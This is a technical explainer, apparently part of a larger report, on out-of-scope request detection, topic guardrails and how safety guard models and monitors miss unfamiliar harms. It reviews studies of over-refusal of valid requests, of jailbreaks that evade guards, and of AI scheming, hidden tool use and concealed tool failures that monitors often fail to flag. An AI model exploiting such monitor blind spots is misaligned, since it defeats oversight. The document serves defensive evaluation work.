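| "Please freeze my account until I'm back from Spain." | (7, 1, 1, 2) | 0.99 | No |
| "The hole in the wall ate my plastic." | (1.5, 2.5, 1.0, 0.5) | 0.58 | Yes |

A threshold of 0.7 handles only the football question correctly. It accepts the request to freeze the account, which the classifier misclassifies as a report of a blocked account, and it rejects the request from the customer whose card is stuck in a machine. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 accepts the stuck-card request and still rejects the football question.

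No threshold can reject the freeze request and accept the stuck card, because the freeze request has the higher MSP. MLS wouldn't help, since the highest logit is 7 for the freeze request and 2.5 for the stuck card. The bank could add a "freeze account" class with an answer that gives the phone number. More examples of how people describe a stuck card would probably raise the classifier's confidence on that request.

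### Language models as intent classifiers

A language model can also reject out-of-scope requests without a confidence threshold. The developer lists the intents in the prompt and allows an answer such as "out of scope", so the rejection comes directly from the model's answer. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) uses prompts of this kind and includes the earlier part of the conversation in them.

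In a test on CLINC150, a small commercial language model had much higher recall than a classifier trained on the dataset. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of intents but no examples. They compared it with a RoBERTa model trained on the full set, including 250 out-of-scope requests, and with a simple classifier based on word counts.

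| System | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | F1 for out-of-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 90.7% | 36.4% | 51.7% |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.0% |

Among these types of system, the one with the lowest accuracy on known intents was the best at rejecting out-of-scope requests.

But the comparison of recall is not quite fair, because the systems wrongly rejected valid requests at very different rates. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of rejections that were correct, so the number of false rejections follows from the table. Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 valid requests (3.5%), and RoBERTa only about 10 (0.2%). Adding a confidence threshold to RoBERTa would have caught more out-of-scope requests but also rejected more valid ones, and the results don't show how much of the gap in recall would have remained.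 CLINC150 has also been public since 2019, so a language model might have been trained on its requests.

The language model also makes it easier to add an intent. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two sets of 75, as if they belonged to two different apps, and trained RoBERTa on one. Its accuracy was 96.8% on that app and 0% on the other, because it could not output a label it had never trained on. Claude, with the relevant list of intents in its prompt, got about 94% on both. To cover a newly launched product, which is unseen but in scope, a developer could add a line to the prompt. But Claude typically took about a second per request, while RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds.

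### More intents and broader intents

Earlier language models did much worse on real customer questions. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) tested seven models from the Claude and Mistral families on six datasets, five of them from deployed chatbots. The prompts included descriptions of the intents and the most similar training examples. The best model on average, Mistral Large, rejected 64% of out-of-scope questions, and the weakest rejected 25%. A small trained classifier rejected 38%, or 49% when its training data included artificial out-of-scope examples, made by deleting or scrambling key words in requests.

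The dataset mattered as much as the model. Claude 3 Haiku rejected 96% of out-of-scope questions on a shopping dataset with eight intents and 59% on another with 13. It rejected only 4% on a dataset with the same 13 intents but questions from a public forum, though that dataset had only 56 out-of-scope questions. On the first 13-intent dataset, Claude 3 Sonnet had a higher overall F1 than Mistral Large (0.77 compared with 0.69) but rejected fewer out-of-scope questions (44% compared with 62%).

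Arora and colleagues wrote a small dataset with 20 narrow intents under two broad headings to find out what makes rejection harder. They gave the models between one and five intents to choose from, and broadened intents by merging up to five narrow ones. Adding intents and broadening them both lowered the AUROC for out-of-scope questions, significantly more for the language models than for the small classifier. Broadening intents hardly affected the language models' accuracy on in-scope questions, so a developer who merges "refund status" and "refund policy" into "refunds" might see no loss of accuracy and still get worse rejection.

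These results seem to conflict with Claude Haiku 4.5's high recall on CLINC150's 150 intents, probably in part because Haiku is a newer model. CLINC150's intents are also narrow, and many of its out-of-scope requests are unlike any of them. A bank with broad intents and customers who ask about neighbouring services should expect results closer to the older results until it has run its own tests.

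For one model, Mistral 7B, Arora and colleagues improved out-of-scope accuracy and F1 by more than 5% by splitting the decision into two steps. They first made the model choose an intent, with no option to reject the question. They then compared the model's internal representations of the question and of training examples for that intent, and rejected the question if they were too different. Measuring distance helped here, as it did for some image classifiers, perhaps because the question is compared with a single intent instead of the whole list.

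*Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3 on known intents improved its classification, but that it still detected unknown intents less well than specialised methods. The paper attributes this weakness to the lack of examples of unknown intents in the fine-tuning data.

Confidence can still help decide which requests need the slower language model. Arora and colleagues ran the small classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off, and sent a question to the language model only when the answers varied. The combination came within about 2% of the language model's performance and took about half as long. In the bank example, this would probably help the customer whose card is stuck, but the freeze request would never reach the language model if the classifier gave the same wrong answer every time.

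### Filters that read the instruction

Many assistants have no list of intents. Instead, the developer describes the assistant's job in a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, and any request unrelated to that job is out of scope. With no known classes, MSP over intents can't be computed.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained a separate filter that takes a system prompt and a user's request and outputs the probability that the request is off-topic. To get training data before an assistant has any users, they had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of prompts and requests, half of them off-topic, and mainly used a subset of about 17,000. Because the system prompt is part of the input, one filter can work for many assistants.

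They tested it on about 17,000 more pairs from the same generator. The last column below is calculated from the precision and recall, assuming half the test pairs were on-topic.

| Method | Off-topic requests caught | Precision | On-topic requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained filter that reads both texts together | 99% | 99% | about 1% |
| Similarity between the two texts, with a threshold | 42% | 97% | about 1% |
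| GPT-4o mini asked to classify the request | 99% | 95% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic requests | 97% | 94% | about 6% |

The most informative comparison is with text similarity, a simple distance score that isn't trained on off-topic examples. At roughly the same rate of false alarms, it caught fewer than half as many off-topic requests as the trained filter. A valid request often shares few words with the instruction. The trained filter was trained on examples of both on-topic and off-topic requests, so "off-topic" is one of its known classes, and its probability doesn't signal novelty the way low MSP does.

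The 99% figures probably overstate how well the filter would work in practice, because GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test pairs. Chua and colleagues report similar results on pairs written by other language models, but they acknowledge that real requests may differ significantly. They also experimented mainly in English, and they note that "off-topic" loses its meaning when an assistant's instruction is very broad.

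The filter also flagged many harmful prompts. When Chua and colleagues paired prompts from collections such as HarmBench with randomly chosen instructions, one version caught 99% of the HarmBench prompts. A request for help with a crime is off-topic for almost any specialised assistant, so the filter can catch it without detecting that it is harmful. It would be much less likely to catch a harmful request that is on-topic, such as the earlier example of a customer secretly moving a mother's savings.

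### Training a model to stay on topic

Developers can instead train the assistant's own language model to decline off-topic requests. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) created 1,080 artificial conversations in nine domains, such as health, travel and banking. Each has a detailed instruction and five "distractors", which are off-topic turns inserted into the conversation. In one example, a user whose flight has just been booked asks how to get a pilot's licence.

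The banking conversations were kept for testing, so the models had not trained on that domain. On distractors written by GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo declined 74.0%, and an in-house model with 43 billion parameters declined 22.9%. After training on the other conversations, the in-house model declined 99.2% of distractors and answered 99.8% of on-topic turns, up from 97.5%. In this test, then, it declined more distractors without wrongly refusing more on-topic turns. The scoring looked for phrases from a standard refusal, such as "I am sorry", so it may have missed some replies that steered the user back to the subject in other words.

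Sreedhar and colleagues found that the artificial distractors were too simple. They asked two experts in dialogue systems to write new ones for 20 banking conversations, and all the general-purpose models did markedly worse on these. The trained models did slightly worse but still performed much better than the general-purpose models.

### Testing assistants on disguised requests

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tests how well assistants stay in scope with only a written instruction. It includes instructions for 21 assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each instruction lists what the assistant may and may not do. It also gives a standard reply for out-of-scope requests and examples of correct answers and refusals.

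Each assistant had 50 valid questions, which ChatGPT-5 wrote and three people checked. The plain off-topic questions were 3,351 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A language model then rewrote each one to look as if it belonged to the assistant's subject, without changing the underlying problem. For example, a maths problem might become a question about appointment times that needs the same calculation. These results are for English.

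| Model | Valid questions refused | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 1.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
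| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated remain "highly operationally unsafe", which is hard to reconcile with the last two rows. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both kinds of off-topic question and almost no valid ones. The conclusion better fits the open-weight models, which made up most of the test. A high refusal rate alone is also a poor guide, because GPT-4o mini refused nearly all off-topic questions but also more than a third of valid ones.

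Answering a disguised off-topic question made some models worse at refusing a plain one next. In tests with a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered a disguised one in the same conversation.

The benchmark leaves out the kind of request that confused Zhang and colleagues' classifiers, such as a customer asking to freeze an account, which is a real banking service that this assistant doesn't offer. An exam question is clearly unrelated to banking, even when disguised. The valid questions were also clear cases, since all three annotators had to agree on them. False refusals would probably be more common for borderline requests.

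### Stricter instructions and false refusals

A developer can move the threshold of a trained filter, but a language model that only answers or refuses has no threshold, so the developer has to reword the instruction and measure the effect. Lei and colleagues tried adding a sentence after each user message that told the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. For Llama 3.3, this raised refusals of disguised questions from 4.2% to 85.4%, while refusals of valid questions rose only from 0.4% to 1.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it raised refusals of disguised questions from 37.3% to 93.8%, but also raised refusals of valid questions from 3.3% to 43.4%.

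The side effects could be worse in other languages. With the added sentence, Mistral accepted slightly more valid questions in English, but in Hindi its acceptance rate fell from 66.6% to 18.6%. Some models were less reliable in Hindi even without the sentence. Qwen 3 (30B) accepted 84.6% of valid questions in English and 71.4% in Hindi. A developer who tested only in English would not see these refusals of valid questions.

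Even a description of what an assistant can do may cause false refusals. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave six language models questions together with a tool they did not need. The median model answered 91% of questions about measurement, but only 37% about indefinite integrals. The losses were largest when the tool did a task similar to the one in the question, such as computing definite integrals. This suggests the models treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what they could answer. The best model in each subject answered all 50 questions, so the problem is avoidable.

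More capable models are not always better at staying within a stated scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents that had to keep their actions within set limits and found adherence rates from 34.4% to 86.7%, with wide variation even among the most capable models. A bank that changes its assistant's model or instruction should therefore test it again with requests for services the bank doesn't offer and with valid requests in unusual wording.

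## What does a safety filter's confidence say about a kind of request it was not trained on?

A guard model's confidence is a poor guide to kinds of harm that were missing from its training data. It measures how clearly the model classifies a request as safe or unsafe, and the model can classify a new kind of harm as safe with high confidence. A chatbot still needs a guard model, because a topic filter can miss harmful requests that are on-topic.

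### How a guard model produces a score

Most recent guard models are language models trained further to write a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the verdict is "unsafe", lists which of 14 harm categories apply. According to its model card, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta takes the probability of the first token (a word or word fragment) as the score for "unsafe" and applies a threshold to it. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes the same kind of output for Llama Guard 4, which also accepts images.

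Researchers often compare only the two label words. With z_s and z_u as the logits of "safe" and "unsafe", Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, applied softmax to these two alone, which gives

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u - z_s)}}.$$

The guard's confidence is the larger of P(unsafe) and P(safe), so it never falls below 50%. The formula also ignores every other word the model might have written. Suppose a guard assigns a probability of 1.8% to "safe", 0.2% to "unsafe", and 98% to words that would begin an ordinary answer. The formula turns this into 90% confidence in "safe", although the model had only a 2% chance of giving a verdict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that one guard model wrote a helpful answer instead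 of a verdict in 13.6% of its responses, and another in 11.1%.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on an application's rules (Qwen, 2025). One version writes the label and a category of harm. Another has a classification head, a small extra output layer that labels each token of a response as the language model produces it.

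The "controversial" label marks disputes about where the line between safe and unsafe should lie, not novelty. To find examples for it, Qwen trained models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, applied them to data they had not trained on, and labeled the examples on which the models disagreed "controversial". If all the models agree that a new kind of harm is safe, it gets the label "safe".

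OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy written by the developer along with the content, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary safety classifiers, which have to infer the policy from labelled examples. A developer can add a new harm to the policy without retraining the model, but somebody has to notice the harm first. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives accuracy figures but no confidence scores, and says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these models.

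When a guard model writes out its reasoning before its label, its confidence score can become almost useless for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested one such guard for images and text, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. This is probably because the reasoning has already determined the label by the time the model writes it. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

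### "Safe" covers everything else

In the image experiments, an input from an unseen class had no correct label, so rejecting it was always right. A guard model has no label for unfamiliar requests either, but one of its two labels, "safe" or "unsafe", is still correct for each of them. For example, a harmless request in a new language is "safe", and a request for help with a new kind of harm is "unsafe".

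Developers also define "unsafe" by listing harms, and label whatever remains "safe". For Qwen3Guard, Qwen divided its policy into fine-grained categories and had language models write example prompts for each, sometimes from keywords such as the names of explosives. It paired unsafe prompts with similar safe ones, such as making a bomb and making a cake, so that the guard would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Some categories are still broad, and "unethical acts" could cover many harms that nobody has thought of yet. But the training examples, as well as the policy's wording, determine which of those harms the guard recognises.

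Under the familiarity hypothesis, an image classifier becomes less confident when familiar features are missing. In a guard model, the absence of features associated with known harms is evidence for "safe", so it can make the guard *more* confident.

A shopping site might use a safety filter trained on examples of violence, self-harm and hate speech, but also want to stop fake reviews.

| Request | z_u − z_s | Verdict and confidence | Correct for the site? |
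|---|---|---|---|
| How to cook rice | −5.0 | Safe, 99.3% | Yes |
| How to build a bomb | 6.0 | Unsafe, 99.8% | Yes |
| How to kill a mosquito | 0.4 | Unsafe, 60% | No |
| Write fifty fake customer reviews | −4.0 | Safe, 98.2% | No |

If the site sends every verdict below 70% confidence to a person, that person will review the mosquito question but not the request for fake reviews. Lowering the threshold on the "unsafe" score would not help much either, because it would have to be below 1.8% to catch that request, and many ordinary requests might score higher than that.

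Liu and colleagues found some evidence that "safe" is the default for many guards. For a prompt containing only a single space, WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%, Llama Guard 2 gave it 98.9% and Llama Guard 3 gave it 90.5%. These classifications are correct because a blank prompt is harmless, but the prompt contained no evidence of a safe purpose. The stricter version of Aegis-Guard gave "safe" only 29.4%. Such a guard might be less likely to allow unfamiliar harmful requests, though it would presumably also flag more unfamiliar harmless ones.

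### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated guard would at least be right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Liu and colleagues tested this with nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

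Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and N is the total number of predictions. Suppose a guard makes 80 predictions at 95% confidence, 64 of them right, and 20 at 60% confidence, 12 of them right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 points in the higher bin and matches it in the lower one, so the ECE is 0.8 × 15% = 12%.

The average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% when the guards labelled prompts, and from 11.4% to 28.0% when they labelled responses. Liu and colleagues describe an ECE above 10% as poor. On one set of prompts they examined closely, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

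The averages combine very different results from different benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests but 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Llama Guard's was 9.0% on the OpenAI dataset and 68.1% on HarmBench's harmful prompts. Calibration also varied with the language model that wrote the response. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on responses from Zephyr. A developer therefore can't reliably estimate a guard's calibration on one benchmark from its calibration on another.

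An unfamiliar style of prompt can apparently make a guard underconfident as well as overconfident. On prompts that used jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means that at least 86% of the verdicts were right. Overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so it can explain at most about 13 points. If both figures come from the same predictions, most of the ECE must come from confidence that was too low.

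### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a labelled sample. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. Liu and colleagues chose T using XSTest, a small set of prompts, and applied it to all the benchmarks. No guard's average ECE fell by more than 3.3 points, and a few guards' averages rose.

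For the more permissive version of Aegis-Guard, the correction carried over poorly to other benchmarks. Its ECE fell from 18.6% to 11.4% on XSTest itself, but the average on the other six prompt benchmarks rose from 22.5% to 23.5%. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot, it rose from 8.2% to 14.9%.

Even if temperature scaling carried over perfectly to new harms, it could not help a guard find them, because with two labels it never changes the order of the scores. For example, if a new harm has a logit difference (unsafe minus safe) of −6 and a harmless request has one of −4, their probabilities of "safe" are 99.8% and 98.2%. With T = 2, these fall to 95.3% and 88.1%, but the new harm still scores as safer. AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate depend only on the order of the scores, so both stay the same.

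Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled sample. It divides the guard's probabilities by those the guard gives to a blank prompt, then rescales them to sum to 1. On prompts, this improved average calibration for five of the six guards but made WildGuard's much worse, raising its average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%.

WildGuard gives a blank prompt 99.5% for "safe" and 0.5% for "unsafe", so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199. A request that WildGuard had scored at 1% unsafe comes out at 67%. This may explain why the ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful prompts but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also contains harmless text. The correction raises the "unsafe" score of every request without adding any information about which unfamiliar requests are harmful.

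### Why good calibration doesn't carry over

Calibration is an average over a particular set of requests, and, as with image classifiers, it doesn't limit how confident a model can be on other inputs. The average can also look good when the model does badly on a small new group of requests. Suppose a guard has labelled 10,000 requests "safe" with 99% confidence, and 9,900 of them are safe. Users then send 500 requests for help with a new kind of harm, and the guard labels these "safe" with 99% confidence too. It is now right on 9,900 of 10,500 requests, or 94.3%. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is less than five points, even though it is wrong about all 500 new requests.

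More generally, suppose the guard was calibrated at confidence p, and new harms now make up a share ε of the requests that it labels "safe" with that confidence. Its accuracy on this group is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon \cdot 0 = (1-\varepsilon)\,p.$$

An engineer who notices the drop could recalibrate the filter to report 94.3% instead of 99%. That score would be accurate on average, but all 10,500 requests would still share it. To find the 500, the engineer needs a signal that differs between them and the other 10,000.

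Guards built since Liu and colleagues' study can be better calibrated. The label-only guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an average ECE of 8.75% for their LLaDA-Guard model on benchmarks it had not trained on, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. They argue that training a guard to predict a single verdict word encourages it to rely on a few telling phrases. When they revealed prompts a little at a time, several existing guards jumped to near certainty at phrases such as "credit card details".

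LLaDA-Guard works in the other direction. It hides parts of the request and measures how well it can reconstruct them when told that the request is unsafe, and again when told that it is safe. Its score is

$$s(x) = \log p(x\mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x\mid \text{safe}).$$

The two terms together contain some information about novelty, because a very unusual request should be hard to reconstruct under either label, but subtracting one from the other removes that information. For example, one request might have log-likelihoods of −52 and −50, and another of equal length might have −302 and −300. The model fits the second far worse, but both get a score of −2, which corresponds to 88% confidence in "safe". The density of the known data cancelled out in the same way in the bell-curve example.

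Better calibration also didn't mean better ranking of unsafe examples above safe ones. Qwen3Guard's largest version averaged 94.1% on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, slightly ahead of LLaDA-Guard's 92.7%.

### Accuracy outside the training data

Guard models also become less accurate on data from a source they were not trained on. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, tested ARBITER, a guard that writes the strongest case for both a harmless and a harmful reading of a prompt, then compares them to reach a verdict. They trained three versions, each on a different dataset, and tested every version on all three datasets. The table shows F1 for the "unsafe" label.

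| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.2% | 84.2% | 71.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9% | 89.1% | 68.0% |
| ToxicChat | 78.9% | 73.4% | 82.3% |

Scores are comparable within each column because the test set stays the same. Versions trained on a different dataset scored 4.9 to 15.7 points lower than the version trained on the matching dataset.

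Much of that loss could come from different labelling rules. Qwen measured F1 for the largest version of Qwen3Guard twice, once counting "controversial" as unsafe and once counting it as safe. On ToxicChat prompts, F1 was 68.9% with the stricter rule and 82.8% with the looser one. On the original Aegis dataset, it was 91.4% with the stricter rule and 76.0% with the looser one. The model's outputs were the same both times, so moving the line between safe and unsafe was enough to change F1 by about 14 or 15 points. All three datasets also cover many of the same kinds of harm, so ARBITER's losses on other datasets are weak evidence about new kinds.

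Young compared prompts from public datasets with 145 prompts written for the study, most of them harmful requests in a plausible professional setting. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. But about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, which most guards label correctly, and only 10 of the new ones were. The ranges below, derived from Young's totals, give a fairer comparison by using harmful prompts alone. Their width reflects uncertainty about the 10 harmless prompts.

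| Guard model | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did catch a smaller share of the new harmful prompts. The other two models caught about the same share of both sets, which contradicts Young's statement that all the models got substantially worse on new prompts. Even so, Llama Guard 3, one of those two, missed more than 70% of the harmful prompts in each set.

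Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts but says the study cannot establish this. The new prompts also differ in style, and some of their labels are disputable. One published example only asks which mechanisms protect against social engineering, the use of deception to obtain access or information, so a guard that allows it has not clearly made a mistake. The new prompts mostly put familiar harms in an unfamiliar setting, so they test sensitivity to wording more than recognition of new harms.

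Neither study reports the guards' confidence when they were wrong. Lek and colleagues come closer by counting wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard made markedly more of these than LLaDA-Guard. Neither developer had held out the benchmarks' types of harm from training, so these errors show that guards make confident mistakes on unfamiliar datasets, but not how often they would do so on a whole new category.

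### What triggers a review in practice

OpenAI's 2025 announcement describes part of a deployed system, in which small, fast classifiers select content in areas such as biology and self-harm for review by a slower reasoning model called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI sets these classifiers for high recall, so they should send it doubtful cases as well as clear ones. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power, which helps explain why OpenAI doesn't send everything to the slower model.

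This arrangement triggers a review when the small classifier is uncertain whether content belongs to a named area. OpenAI does not disclose the thresholds, or whether content can also trigger a review by being unlike the training data. If it can't, a new kind of biological request that the small classifier places outside biology with high confidence would never reach Safety Reasoner, even if Safety Reasoner would have detected the harm.

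## Can a separate novelty score catch harmful requests the filter has not seen?

A separate novelty score helps a guard model catch some kinds of harm that were missing from its training data, but other kinds still get through almost every time. The score can also flag nearly all harmless input of an unfamiliar kind. In a 2026 benchmark built to test this, adding two novelty scores raised the share of unseen failures caught from 31% to 39%, without adding false alarms on familiar conversations. But one of the scores led the monitor to flag 98% of harmless conversations in Swahili.

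### Failures left out of the training data

Researchers can't easily test an existing guard model on new harms, because its developers trained it on large collections of safety data that may already cover them. Even a new harm would probably enter the training data of later guards. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided both problems by training their own guards on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), consists of that training data and tests for failures that the data leaves out.

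The guards were trained on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from a public collection of conversations with an assistant. A language model wrote responses with a prescribed level of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each response was. The guards were built on pretrained language models, whose pretraining data probably described many of the excluded failures. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later training, and the guards' low recall on several of the failures supports this claim.

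| Failure | What the conversation contains | Unusual part |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A prompt that gets around the assistant's safety training | Prompt |
| Missing tools | An assistant that invents a software tool or hides a tool's failure | Prompt |
| Hidden tool use | An assistant that secretly uses a tool, for example to send away the user's data | Prompt |
| Insecure code | Code with security holes | Prompt |
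| Scheming | Written reasoning that reveals a harmful aim and a plan to avoid detection | Response |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flattery in place of a truthful answer | Response |
| Controlling behaviour | Advice that subtly steers the user into harm | Response |

MOOD scores whole conversations, including the assistant's responses, so it tests more than request screening. The prompts in the last three rows come from the same source as the training prompts, so a filter that read only prompts would have little basis for telling them apart. The jailbreak results are the most relevant to refusing harmful requests.

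To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues had a language model look for them in samples of the training and test data. It found controlling behaviour in 7.8% of the sampled guard-training conversations, jailbreaks in 2.9% and each of the other failures in less than 1.5%. They attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. But the guards caught controlling behaviour more often than any other unseen failure, so some overlap may have helped them.

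### Adding novelty to the guard's score

The first novelty score is perplexity. Feng and colleagues trained a language model to predict the safe training conversations word by word, then measured how badly it predicted new ones. The second is the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's features and those of the safe training conversations. Both are added to the guard's score with a weight λ:

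$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{novelty}}(x).$$

The weight λ is necessary because Mahalanobis distances typically lie between 50 and 100, while the guard's logits are much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on known harms, so the choice used no examples of unseen failures. When they used both novelty scores, they normalised and averaged them first.

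As a made-up example, suppose λ is 0.1 and the monitor flags any conversation whose combined score is above 5. A new kind of jailbreak with a guard score of −2 and a distance of 85 gets 6.5, so the monitor flags it. Insecure code at the same distance but with a guard score of −5 gets 3.5 and passes. A weighted sum therefore differs from a rule that flags a conversation when either score is high, because moderate novelty can get a borderline conversation flagged but not one that the guard very confidently scores as safe.

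Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of safe test conversations that resembled the training data. The table gives recall for guards built on the language model Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
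| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| **Average as published** | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| **Average of the seven unseen failures** | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

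The published averages include the known harms as an eighth test set, which makes performance on unseen failures look better than it was. Leaving out the known harms lowers every average but increases the gain from the two novelty scores, from 6.9 to 7.9 points. The averages below cover only the seven unseen failures unless otherwise noted.

The guard alone flagged essentially none of the 1,998 conversations with insecure code, although its threshold flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. So it rated the insecure code as safer than that 1% of harmless conversations. We would expect this if the guard treats the absence of familiar signs of harm as evidence of safety.

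The improvement also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. When Feng and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, using both scores together raised the published average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, using both raised it from 44.1% to 50.2%, and Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 56.3%.

Two other ways of measuring novelty did less well. An ensemble of five guards, scored by its highest output, caught 29.5% of unseen failures on average, slightly fewer than a single guard. The guards' outputs were highly correlated, so they disagreed too little to help. Feng and colleagues also asked a general instruction-following model how certain it was that a conversation complied with a set of written principles. Adding that answer to the guard's score raised average recall to 34.0% with Gemma 2 9B, but lowered it with the smallest model they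 tested.

### Where each score helps

Perplexity is an average over all the words in a conversation, so it works best when many of them are unusual. Extreme flattery contains many such words, but when an assistant hides a tool's failure, the misleading part may be a single sentence.

A word's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If every word in a 300-word conversation has a loss of 2, the conversation's perplexity is e², or 7.4. Raising the loss of ten words to 8 raises the average loss to 2.2 and the perplexity to only 9.0. Raising the loss of half the words to 4 instead raises the average to 3 and the perplexity to 20.1, although no single word is as surprising as those ten.

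Adding perplexity lowered recall on both kinds of tool deception. One likely reason is that tool calls follow a rigid format with many repeated names, which makes them easier to predict than ordinary conversation. Their low perplexity would then partly offset a high harm score from the guard.

Feng and colleagues plotted the features of their largest guard, built on Qwen2.5 32B, along the features' main directions of variation to see what Mahalanobis distance responds to. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophancy and controlling behaviour also lay near this line, while tool deception and insecure code lay further from it. Feng and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance helped most on the failures furthest from the line.

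Recall improved more on insecure code than on jailbreaks only in relative terms. With the 32B guard, it rose from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code, which counts as an infinite relative increase. On jailbreaks, it rose from 32.0% to 54.2%, which is far more useful. The guard still missed most of the insecure code, even though that code was visibly unusual in the feature space.

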